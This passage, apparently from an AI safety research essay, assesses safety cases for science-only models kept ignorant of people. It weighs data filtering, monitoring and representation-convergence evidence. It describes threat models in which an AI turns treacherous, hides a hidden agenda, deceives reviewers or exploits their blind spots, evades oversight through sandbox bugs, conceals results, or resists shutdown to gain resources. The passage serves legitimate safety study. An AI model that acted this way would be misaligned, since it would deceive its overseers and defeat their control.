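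His most important argument for a safety case is that a system's ignorance of people offers less protection as it becomes more capable. He mostly accepts that this ignorance helps when a system is only somewhat more capable than people. A treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to defy its developers, requires modelling them, so such a system couldn't carry one out. He is much more worried about a far more capable science-only system. If it had goals, it might want more resources, and so have reason to learn about the outside world and the people in it. It could learn quickly and then act against them. He hopes that good oversight during training could instead let developers produce a system that really tries to do what people want.

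Garrabrant replies that the two approaches have different kinds of risk. A system that learns to reason without people may be hard to understand, while one that learns from them may be impossible to oversee properly. He isn't confident about which risk is lower. He is pessimistic about all the current plans, so he wants researchers to keep both options open, and he thinks far fewer of them are working on the one without human models.

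I think Shah is right about scale, but a safety case can partly address this by limiting how capable the systems it covers can be. The developer would then need evidence about how capable a model can become before ignorance stops protecting anyone. Shah's preference for oversight also doesn't show that the monitoring claim would hold, because the oversight he describes does much more than a monitor that only checks for thoughts about people. It includes feedback on a model's reasoning during training, and adversarial training, which looks for situations where the model behaves badly.

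### Removing goals instead of knowledge

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would model people freely but have no goals. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). Removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. They restrict both affordances and goals in case one restriction fails.

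The proposed system has a world model, which generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses these theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. It would make these estimates about human behaviour as well as molecules. Bengio and colleagues say that a system doesn't have to be an agent to model agents, just as it doesn't have to be an agent to design a good experiment.

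*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) describes the version now under development at LawZero. Before training, the developers rewrite text so that each claim has a source. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a particular person said so, and the model can learn why people say false things without learning to repeat them. Training also never gives the model feedback about what its predictions caused, a property called consequence invariance in the paper. Without it, the model could learn to make predictions that bring about particular outcomes.

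The Scientist AI approach deals with the audit problem by not rewarding the model for pleasing its judges, although the model would know a great deal about them. A science-only model would know little about its judges, but rewards for approval could still teach it to mislead them, so the data claim would be considerably stronger if training also left out those rewards.

The two camps disagree about whether modelling people tends to create agents. Kumar and Garrabrant think it makes agent-like subsystems slightly more likely. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training method would count against a hidden agenda. The method favours theories with shorter descriptions, so a theory that takes ten extra bits to describe starts out 1,024 (2¹⁰) times less probable. They also expect a theory with a hidden agenda to make worse predictions, because the agenda would use up limited computation. They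 say this threat needs more research, and that nobody has yet shown the underlying methods work at the scale of the largest current models.

A lack of goals would not prevent misuse either. Bengio and colleagues note that a user could ask a Scientist AI to design a bioweapon or to write propaganda to influence an election. Training a model only on science would probably make it bad at writing the propaganda but no worse at designing the weapon.

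### Which harms the claims cover

The table sets the three claims against five kinds of harm, assuming in each case that the developer has managed to establish the claim.

| Harm | No data about people | Few options | Monitor for thoughts about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating operators | Large effect, unless training rewards approval | Some effect: fewer attempts at a persuasive message | Large effect |
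| Evading oversight | Some effect: the model can't predict what reviewers miss, but may find flaws in software | Some effect: fewer ways around a safeguard | Some effect: misses evasion that involves no thought about people |
| Hazardous designs | Almost none | Some effect on hazards nobody asked for | Almost none |
| Physical side effects | Almost none, and possibly harmful | Mixed: fewer strange plans, but also fewer safe alternatives | Almost none |
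| Misuse by people | Little: mainly limits propaganda and fraud | Little: users can repeat requests | Little: the user can do the thinking about people |

Ignorance of people mainly helps with the first two harms, and it protects only partly against evasion. A model can exploit a bug in its sandbox without knowing anything about the programmer. It might also use decision theory or game theory to reason about its overseer as an abstract agent. Both are branches of mathematics, so developers might include them in the training data without considering this risk. Garrabrant finds reasoning about agents in general less frightening than reasoning about people, but still frightening, and Shah agrees that a design of this kind should probably exclude both.

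The model's ignorance protects against hazardous designs only indirectly. The model can't tailor a dangerous design to its reviewers' blind spots, so they are somewhat more likely to notice the danger. That doesn't help if the person reading the design wants a poison, or if the hazard is too new for anyone to recognise.

A model's ignorance of people could make side effects worse. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that explicit task descriptions usually leave out things we care about, and that it is hard to see how a machine could fill them in without modelling people. An engineer asked for a cheaper solvent knows not to choose one that poisons the cleaners, but a model that has no information about cleaners would need that requirement stated explicitly.

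Hubinger expects that the best STEM AIs would, in the limit, probably be malign, which makes these gaps more serious. He argues that they would have convergent instrumental goals, which are subgoals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, that help with almost any final goal, even one that has nothing to do with people. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems could still use more computers, which people might want for something else. Knowing little about people would make it harder for the system to get those computers by persuasion, but it wouldn't remove the conflict.

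## Whether convergence reaches things absent from the training data

The claim about data assumes that a model taught nothing about people has no concepts of people. Convergence would undermine that assumption if every capable learner developed human concepts whatever it studied. Even a model trained only on crystals would eventually develop the concepts of belief, promise and deception, and filtering its data would only delay this. Both the data claim and the alienness claim would then fail.

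Only the strongest form of convergence, universal concepts, has this consequence. So we need to know how much the models in existing studies converged, and what data they were trained on.

### Measuring agreement

Most of the evidence uses the mutual nearest-neighbour score from the copper example. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k items that models A and B place closest to item i, the score over n items is

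s = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

with a chance level of k/(n − 1).

Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They scored each pair of models by the average share of an image's ten nearest neighbours that were also among its caption's ten nearest. Chance would give a score of about 0.01. The best pair scored 0.16, which means that fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. The paper leaves open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

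The case for convergence depends more on how agreement changes as models improve. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a standard set of tasks agreed more with one another than the weaker ones did. If this trend continued, much more capable models would agree much more closely.

### Corrections for chance

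Scores can also rise with model size for reasons unrelated to shared concepts, and Gröger and colleagues identify two. First, some measures give higher scores to models with more coordinates, even when the embeddings are independent. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model, for example, involves 768 pairs of layers.

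To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the images and captions so that they no longer match, and then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score:

s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes about 0.07.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One popular measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole arrangement of items. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, which is why they make a narrower claim about shared neighbourhoods.

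Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove or even reverse a trend when it is applied to the best match over all layers. The threshold for CKA tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance score, and that score can grow faster with model size than the real score. In one family of language models with only three sizes, the correction changed the correlation between size and alignment from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families they studied. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

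Their results only partly support the original hypothesis, though. In another family, normalising the embeddings differently changed the correlation from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. The trend is a poor basis for predicting what much larger models will do, because a routine preprocessing choice can reverse it.

### Larger collections

A collection of 1,024 images is also quite sparse. If it contains only two cars, each model will probably make them neighbours, because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched for neighbours in much larger collections. With enough images to choose from, the models may reasonably pick different neighbours. A vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make.

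With k fixed at 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 on the 1,024 pairs to 0.008 on 15 million. The larger collection came from a different source, which may explain some of the fall. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 as the collections grew, so the measure doesn't fall close to zero for every pair. The overlap between vision and language also stayed stable when k was kept at one hundredth of the collection's size.

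Shi and colleagues attribute much of this to a change of scale. The ten nearest items out of 15 million are far more similar to one another than the ten nearest out of 1,024, so models must agree on finer distinctions in the larger test. In their own experiment, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 images. The overlap barely changed between language models that differed only in their random starting point.

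The two accounts are mostly compatible. Vision and language models agree on broad categories but much less on the arrangement within them. Koepke and colleagues tried to close the gap with longer captions, since a short caption leaves out most of what an image shows. This helped only up to about 100–250 words. They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones don't continue the original trend when ranked by reasoning and knowledge tests.

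### Relations without distances

Models might still agree about which items are related beyond close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with minimum spanning trees, which connect all n items with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length. The paper found that more capable models share more of these links, and concluded that relations converge globally as well as locally.

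However, the tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues calculate that these make up about 88% of the links that vision and language models share. The tree therefore mostly measures nearest-neighbour agreement again.

The result on distances from You and colleagues is harder to explain away. Models can agree on which items are close together while disagreeing considerably about the distances between them. The researchers gave each shared link less credit the more the two models disagreed about its length. At a moderately strict setting, where a 1% disagreement removes about 63% of a link's credit, only 5–6% of the original agreement remained, and it also rose less with capability.

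Other recent work is more favourable to convergence. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) studies joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn by predicting the representation of one observation from that of another. Balestriero and LeCun prove that separately trained models of this kind learn the same representation up to a rotation, provided each training pair consists of two observations of one scene. They also trained a text model this way. Although it had only 109 million parameters, its representations matched those of image models better than did those of any language model they tested, including some with 72 billion parameters. How a model learns may therefore matter more for convergence than its size.

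*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) looks at what representations do as well as how they are arranged. For each word or image class, the method finds the internal direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. A single rotation approximately maps these directions from a language model to an image classifier that never learned from text. If one rotates the language model's direction for an object into the classifier, the classifier scores that object above almost all others, even if the object was not used to fit the rotation.

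In this last result, the researchers held the objects out of the fitting but not out of the training. The classifier had seen pictures of them and the language model had read about them, so the result doesn't show convergence on something absent from the training data. The same is true of the other comparisons between vision and language. Balestriero and LeCun's theorem even requires that the observations show the same scene.

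The results also depend on which items one compares. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two representations can have the same structure on one set of inputs and differ elsewhere. For example, they could score perfectly when compared on metals and still differ completely on people.

### Models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence about a science-only model. It compares 59 models on molecules, materials and proteins. Some read molecules as strings of characters, others use atoms' positions in space, and others read protein sequences. A few are general language models trained on data from the internet, so not all of this is evidence about models without human data.

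The scientific models agreed well by the standards of this field. On small molecules, models that read strings aligned more closely with models that use atomic positions than the best-aligned language and vision models do with each other. Sequence-based and structure-based protein models agreed almost twice as closely as the best of these small-molecule pairs. Models also became more similar to the best materials model as their own energy predictions improved. Edamadaka and colleagues compared only each model's last layer, so a search over layers can't have inflated these scores.

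Shared training data explains part of the agreement between models. On familiar materials, two models with different designs but the same training data agreed more than two with the same design but different data. One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but was still only weakly aligned with the other strong models.

In the most relevant test, Edamadaka and colleagues gave the models large, complex molecules, which were unfamiliar to the many models trained on inorganic materials. Nearly all the models made poor predictions and fell back on representations with little information about the molecules. By some global measures, these representations were more alike than those of familiar materials, because they all lacked the same information. Which models were similar now depended more on their design than on their training data.

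Models can also agree through shared ignorance, so a high alignment score alone does not show that they have learned universal concepts. Molecules and crystals consist of atoms that obey the same physics, yet knowledge of one did not give these models a good representation of the other. This is evidence against convergence on things absent from the training data, at least for present models, and going from molecules or crystals to people is a much bigger step.

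However, the models are small and narrow, and most of them do little besides predict energies and forces. A general reasoner might transfer more of what it has learned. Edamadaka and colleagues expect more diverse training data to help, and if so, the collapse is a limitation of today's models rather than a permanent one.

### Chess and planetary orbits

People often cite AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, as an example of a machine finding human concepts for itself. It started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested whether its internal states contained concepts that human players use, such as the balance of material, mobility and threats to the king. They fitted simple models, called probes, to predict each concept's value from the network's internal states at different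 layers and stages of training. Many concepts became predictable as the program improved.

AlphaZero learned human chess concepts such as king safety without training on human games, which is good evidence that people and machines can reach the same concepts independently. But its training included millions of chess positions, and the safety of a king is a feature of a position. Human players also know that opponents get tired, panic when short of time and dislike giving back a pawn they have just won. Self-play would not teach a program these things about people, and there is no sign that AlphaZero learned them.

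A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but it doesn't show that the program uses the concept as a player would.

Even when a model observes something and predicts it well, it may not have learned the concept a scientist would expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted their future positions accurately. Newton explained such paths by a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. To see whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it a little further to predict this force, but its predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that matched those predictions, they got one that made no physical sense, and different samples of solar systems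 gave different formulas.

The model had apparently found shortcuts that predicted orbits well enough. Huh and colleagues exempt special-purpose systems like this one from their hypothesis. A general science-only model would have to predict falling objects and tides as well as orbits, so it would have more reason to find the law that governs all three. It wouldn't have a similar reason to find concepts of people, because they wouldn't make any of its tasks easier.

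### The natural latents theorem

The strongest theoretical argument for shared concepts is a theorem in John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025). A latent is a variable that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. Temperature is a latent for someone who sees only the movements of molecules. The theorem gives conditions under which one agent's latents must be translatable into another's.

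Suppose a factory makes coins with different biases, and we toss one coin 2,000 times. Call the first thousand results X₁ and the second thousand X₂. The bias of the coin, Λ, has two useful properties:

- Mediation: once we know the bias, the first thousand tosses tell us nothing more about the second thousand. Formally, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: we can work out the bias, at least approximately, from either set of tosses alone. Formally, Λ ≈ f₁(X₁) ≈ f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

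Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with both properties "natural". A second agent might make the same predictions about the tosses but explain them with a different latent, M. If M also satisfies mediation, anyone who knows M can calculate Λ.

The proof is short if we ignore approximation. Given M, the two sets of tosses are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent. But both always equal Λ, and two independent quantities can only be certain to agree if neither varies. So once we know M, Λ has only one possible value. Wentworth and Lorell also prove approximate versions, in which small errors in the conditions lead to small errors in the translation.

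This result is strong because it assumes nothing about how the second agent works. The agent could be a person, a neural network or something less familiar. Wentworth and Lorell also show that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions would guarantee a translation.

The theorem requires both agents to make the same predictions about the same observables. Many concepts of people probably come close to being natural latents. We can often tell that someone is angry from either her face or her voice, and her anger explains much of why the two are correlated. An AI that predicted faces and voices as well as we do would need something in its model that mediates between them, and we could translate that into our concept of anger. A model that predicts only the properties of crystals doesn't predict faces or voices, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

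It also doesn't show whether a real network stores its latents in a form anyone could find. The orbit model predicted its observables well, but the researchers could not extract a sensible law from it.

### What a model could know about people it has never observed

Information theory gives a limit that holds however capable the model is. Let D be the training data, W the model's weights after training and P some fact about people. The weights depend on the data and on random choices that have nothing to do with P, so

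I(W; P) ≤ I(D; P)

where I is mutual information. The model can't end up with more information about P than its data contained. If the reviewers at a laboratory happen to trust reports with many charts, and nothing in the data is related to this, the model can only guess. Huh and colleagues suggest a similar cap on the agreement between two models, set by the information that their inputs share.

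In practice the right-hand side won't be exactly zero, since scientific data contain traces of the people who collected them. The inequality also limits only information about facts that could have been otherwise, not what a model can work out by reasoning. For example, one can prove from the rules of a simple card game that the best strategy sometimes bluffs by betting on a bad hand. A model with enough mathematics could discover this without learning that people exist.

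A science-only model might therefore arrive at a general concept of an agent, and of misleading an agent, by pure reasoning, but it couldn't work out what people in particular believe, fear or overlook. Even a very powerful model couldn't derive this from physics, although people are made of atoms, because the laws of physics permit an enormous number of possible creatures. Which ones exist, and what they are like, depends on accidents of evolution and history that the laws don't determine.

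Much of what makes manipulation effective is in this second category, particular facts about people. A model that has only the general concept of an agent could still conceal a result if it knew that an overseer would otherwise stop it, but it wouldn't know which lies people believe. The training data can therefore support a claim that the model is ignorant of particular facts about people, but not that it lacks the abstract idea of an agent.

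Convergence could still make the claim more fragile after a leak. Huh and colleagues discuss William Molyneux's question of whether a person born blind who gained sight could recognise by eye the shapes they knew by touch. They argue that the person couldn't do so immediately but would learn quickly, because the new experience would fit concepts they already had, and they cite evidence that children who gain sight do learn this fast. A science-only model that already understood goals, feedback and information might likewise start making sense of people after seeing only a few emails, while a model without those concepts would need many more.

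It is unclear how far the comparison holds. A blind person has touched the cube before seeing it, but a science-only model has never encountered promises. General concepts would help, but the model would still have to learn from examples which sounds and marks people treat as binding.

### Objections to universal abstractions

Philosophers have given several reasons to doubt that the world has a single best set of concepts. One is that concepts depend on the needs of whoever uses them. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll, whose work Koepke and colleagues use to interpret their results, held that each animal lives in its own perceived world, or *Umwelt*. A tick responds to warmth, and a bat to echoes. The concept "weed" is an even clearer example, since a plant is a weed only if somebody doesn't want it there.

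The natural latents theorem suggests a partial reply. A natural latent leaves evidence in many places, so creatures with different needs and senses can still discover it. Ticks and bats might both have some use for the difference between a living mammal and a rock. The reply fails for "weed", because nothing about the plant alone shows that it is a weed. But this only means that some concepts are more universal than others. A science-only model is least likely to find those that depend on human purposes.

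Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) raises a different worry. Goodman defined something as "grue" if we have examined it before a certain time and it is green, or if we haven't and it is blue. Every emerald examined before then is both green and grue, so the evidence alone doesn't determine which concept to use for later ones. A learner has the same problem with any finite training set.

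The usual reply to Goodman's problem is that learners prefer simple concepts and that green is simpler than grue. Huh and colleagues rely on a similar preference when they argue that deep networks tend towards simple solutions. But what counts as simple may depend on the learner. The scientific models in Edamadaka and colleagues' study became similar to others of the same design when given unfamiliar molecules. This is roughly what Goodman's problem would lead us to expect, because a learner has to rely on its own tendencies where it has no data.

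John Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) develops a further objection, which applies to concepts of people. Money, promises and marriages exist because people collectively treat certain things as money, promises and marriages. A complete chemical analysis of a banknote won't reveal what it can buy. Anyone who observes the people involved could learn such concepts, but this makes the concepts available only to observers of people, which is what the data claim needs.

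Convergence between AI systems may also be weaker evidence about the world than it seems. Huh and colleagues admit that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, and that models may look alike partly for this reason. AlphaZero is a reasonable counterexample, since it had no human games to imitate. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that two systems could also converge on a distinction for which people have no adequate description.

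These objections are much stronger against the idea that a capable learner will find every human concept than against agreement on copper, temperature or king safety in chess. That suits the data claim fairly well, but the objections are arguments about what to expect, and a safety case would need a measurement.

### An experiment on missing concepts

No one appears to have published a study that trained increasingly capable general models without data about people and tested whether they developed concepts of people anyway. The experiment would be expensive at full scale, but a smaller version seems feasible.

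Researchers could train models of several sizes on recordings of moving things, such as particles, planets, fluids and machines, but no living creatures. A second group would get the same recordings plus some of people, represented as positions over time. A third group would get recordings with the order of events scrambled, to show how much an ordinary network can do without having learned any science. All three groups would receive inputs in the same format, so that an unfamiliar format couldn't explain a failure.

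The first test would allow no learning about people. Researchers would fit a rotation between a model from the first group and one from the second, using only physical concepts such as collision and orbit. They would then use it to map the second model's direction for a human concept, such as "is looking for something", into the first model. If universal concepts exist, the mapped direction should help to pick out people who are looking for something, and should do so better in larger models. The method always produces a direction, whether or not the concept is there, so researchers should compare the result with thousands of random directions and with directions from the scrambled group.

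A second test would measure how quickly the models learn about people. Researchers would give each model 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled recordings of people and compare how many each needed to reach the same accuracy. If the physics models needed 1,000 recordings and the scrambled models needed 10,000, general knowledge would have let the physics models learn about people from a tenth as many recordings, so a leak a tenth the size could be dangerous.

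Researchers should choose the measures, layers and preprocessing before they see any results, because those choices have easily reversed trends in the studies so far. If the physics models passed the first test, and larger ones did better, filtering the training data would not keep concepts of people out of a capable science-only model. If the physics models scored at chance at every size, while the second group passed a matching test with a rotation fitted the same way, the concepts would have to come from data about people, at least in this setting and up to the largest model tested.

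## Whether knowledge of humans can be kept out of scientific data

If a model can learn about particular people only from data that contain information about them, its developers need to keep that information out. They could claim success in three ways, from strongest to weakest:

1. No human data: training used no information about people at all.
2. Complete filtering: the original material contained information about people, but none of it remains after filtering.
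3. Limited inference: some information about people remains, but the model cannot infer much about them from it.

A safety case only needs to show that a model can infer a limited amount about humans from its scientific data. Stronger claims, such as that the data contains no information about humans, are tempting because nobody would then have to measure what the model can infer, which would save a lot of work.

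### How people leave traces in scientific data

The claim that a training set contains no human data is false for almost any useful set, because people choose what to study, build the instruments and write up the results.

Units and instruments probably reveal the least about humans. Decimal numbers hint that people have ten fingers, and the Celsius scale hints at an interest in water. Many laboratories take measurements at around 20 °C and record less data at weekends. With enough such data, a model might infer that the experimenters like mild temperatures and rest every seven days, but this wouldn't help it much to deceive them.

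The choice of research problems reveals more about people. Scientists publish far more measurements of drugs, crops and battery materials than of equally complicated substances that nobody needs. A model could use this imbalance to learn roughly what people value and fear. A filter that checks one entry at a time can't remove this information, because it lies in the number of entries on each subject.

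Developers can fairly easily delete authors' names, acknowledgements and citations, but the authors' assumptions about their readers are harder to remove. A textbook proof skips the steps that mathematicians find obvious and spells out the ones they find hard. A large collection of proofs therefore contains a good deal of evidence about what is "easy to understand", which was Yudkowsky's example of a concept that an AI might lack. Formal proofs, which a computer checks line by line, contain less of this evidence.

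Scientific papers also vary in reliability. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which language models absorbed claims from reliable sources more than those from unreliable ones. A model that does this with scientific papers has learned something about the people who wrote them, even if it has never seen their names.

Software may be the worst route for knowledge of humans to enter scientific data. Scientific code comes with comments, error messages and instructions for users. Its revision history also shows which mistakes reviewers missed, because someone had to fix them later. Knowledge of what reviewers miss is close to what Kumar and Garrabrant most want to keep from a model, because it could help a flawed design pass review.

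Medicine is full of information about people. Clinical trials report pain, depression and whether patients took their pills. They often use placebos because patients' expectations affect how they feel, and don't tell doctors which patients received the real drug because doctors' expectations can also affect the results. A model that understood the reasons for these precautions would know quite a lot about how people fool themselves. Developers could leave out medicine, neuroscience and animal behaviour, but those are large parts of science.

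Genomes contain less of the information a manipulator needs. A genome may show that someone has a high risk of heart disease, but it shows little about which arguments would convince them. Leaving out human genomes also seems to limit somewhat what a model learns about human biology. *Language modelling techniques for analysing the impact of human genetic variation* (2025) reports that Evo, a model of DNA, failed to predict how mutations affect human proteins. This may be because Evo was trained only on prokaryotes, such as bacteria.

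Human grading can reintroduce information about people after developers have removed it from the data. Each pass or fail that people give a model's answers during training carries up to one bit of information about what the graders accept, so 100,000 grades could carry up to 100,000 bits. With good graders, most of that information would be about chemistry, but some would be about the errors they miss. Proof checkers and laboratory measurements could replace the graders, but only for problems whose answers they can check.

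A model trained entirely on simulated particles would come closest to using no human data. But it could learn only the consequences of the laws people programmed into the simulator, so it would be much less useful for discovering new laws.

### What a filter misses

Complete filtering is very hard at the scale of modern training sets. Take an illustrative set of one trillion tokens, of which 1% concern people. If a filter misses 0.1% of that material, the number of tokens left is

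10¹² × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁷

These ten million tokens are only about one in 100,000 of the filtered set, but they are as much text as a hundred novels.

A miss rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the study of bioweapons-related text mentioned earlier, used a list of 6,178 technical terms to find documents to remove. On two test sets, the list caught about 98% of those documents. A filter that missed 2% of the material about people would leave 200 million tokens of it in the illustrative set, the length of two thousand novels.

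Text about people would probably be harder to detect, because words like "agreed" and "wanted" are common in all kinds of writing, while virology terms rarely appear outside virology. Even with virology terms, 42% of the flagged documents in one test set and 56% in the other did not need to be removed.

Developers could run a second filter over whatever the first one lets through. If each filter misses 2% of the text it should remove and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.04% of that text gets past both, or four million tokens out of ten billion. But their mistakes would probably be related, because a passage that hints at somebody's motives without mentioning anyone is hard for any filter to recognise.

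A language model can learn something about a subject from only a few million tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from short phrases quoted in English text. Its developers detected only about 10 megabytes of French in the training set, which is a few million tokens. However, French quotations in English documents are unusually easy to learn from, because the surrounding text often explains what they mean. A model may learn much less from stray remarks about people in a chemistry paper.

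### What filtering does to language models

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text and another after removing every document that contained at least two terms from their list. The filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set.

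They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology related to bioweapons. Many questions were easy to guess. Each had four options, but always choosing the longest one scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone.

On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered model 35%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a little under half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. In another version of the test, where the models judged each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

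The filtered models resisted further training on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could resist. Further training on Wikipedia articles did not restore any of the missing knowledge. That result is hard to apply to knowledge of people, because Wikipedia is full of information about them.

O'Brien and colleagues hope that the difficulty of collecting the right material would slow down anyone trying to restore the dangerous knowledge. They note that the collection they used, together with its test questions and a companion set on other hazards, cost more than US$200,000 to make. Material about people, by contrast, is free and available almost everywhere.

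The filter gave little protection when the researchers supplied the missing material in the prompt. They used a language model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and showed the models each abstract with its question. The filtered models and the unfiltered one all answered well. An additional safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, largely prevented this. But none of the defences they tried withstood further training combined with supplied text. A science-only model that reads English could probably use a paragraph about its reviewer in a similar way.

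O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Knowledge of people includes both kinds. The fact that a particular reviewer skips the appendices appears in few documents, so developers might well remove it. But evidence that people trust confident statements appears in an enormous number of documents.

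Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine from language models while keeping biology. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting individual tokens, which might remove only the clause about infections from an article on farming. When they deleted tokens, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. When they deleted whole documents, the factor was about 30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

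Deleting tokens suits scientific data, where many traces of people occur inside passages about something else. However, the most effective version replaces each deleted token with a special marker, which shows where the deletions are, and the model might learn what usually surrounds them. Rathi and Radford also found that a simple classifier could use the filtered models' internal states to tell medical text from other text almost as well as with the unfiltered model's, but had more trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A science-only model's internal states might similarly indicate that a passage is about something missing from its training, without indicating what.

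The gap between filtered models and unfiltered models trained with the same compute grew with size. But a safety case has to limit what the model knows about people, and a large gap doesn't guarantee that. The filtered models still got better at medical text as they grew, only more slowly. Suppose developers trained a filtered model with a million times the compute of the largest model in the study, and filtered models still needed 7,000 times as much compute to match unfiltered ones. The new model would be as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 140 times the compute of the study's largest. This calculation probably overstates the problem, because the factor of 7,000 would probably keep growing.

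### Models of proteins and DNA

Some biological models are closer to the science-only design because they have never been trained on ordinary prose. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the proteins in a large database and others on the same database without viral proteins. Filtering generally worsened predictions about viral proteins, especially in the larger models, while predictions about other proteins stayed about as good.

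In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effects. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation with laboratory results on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 when all viral proteins were filtered out of the training data. The filtered models therefore got about a third of the improvement, presumably because viral proteins have a lot in common with other proteins.

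Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance and cost less than 80 US dollars in computing, even for the largest model. This is a problem for developers who publish their models, because anyone could retrain them this way.

Another result matters more for the claim of limited inference, because it shows that later training on harmless material can partly restore a capability that a filter suppressed. The researchers trained the largest filtered model further on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model as it was before any such training. An unfiltered model with the same extra training was still 0.091 ahead. On a separate set of tests, training on the permitted data closed only 33% of the gap.

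More encouragingly for filtering, when Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viruses from the training data, performance fell mostly within those viruses' families. The models apparently needed data on a family to become good at it. But the team trained only one model for each combination of model size and dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Much of the lost performance also came from a single family, the one on which the unfiltered models performed best.

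Before releasing Evo 2, a later version of the DNA model, its developers left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants and animals. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training would restore the missing knowledge. After brief training on related viruses, Evo 2 could predict the genomes of a species it had never seen about as well as familiar DNA. When the researchers held back a whole genus, a broader group than a species, further training helped much less or not at all.

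They also looked for the missing knowledge in Evo 2's internal representations, before any further training, by fitting a probe to predict the effects of mutations in viruses. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.159 with laboratory results, compared with 0.034 for the model's own outputs on a slightly larger set of mutations. A developer who tested only the outputs could therefore have underestimated how much of this knowledge the model contained.

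It is less clear how much of this Evo 2 had learned, because the probe was trained on 5,600 measured mutations. Wei and colleagues ran the same test on an ordinary language model with no training on DNA sequences. The difference they report implies that its correlation was about 0.10, roughly two thirds of Evo 2's. Both correlations are low, and the researchers say Evo 2's abilities in this area remain limited.

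These biological models recovered the missing knowledge most easily when their data still included something similar, and a virus species usually has close relatives. The closest thing to people in a science-only model's data might be chimpanzees, if the data include animal behaviour at all. But if a few documents about one reviewer leak in, the model may be able to apply much of what it learns to the other reviewers.

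### Inference from scattered hints

Filters usually examine one document or token at a time, so they can miss a fact that no single document contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could infer such facts. In one of five tasks, they fine-tuned a model on distances between well-known cities and a city identified only by a number. None of the training examples named that city. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions, without writing out its reasoning.

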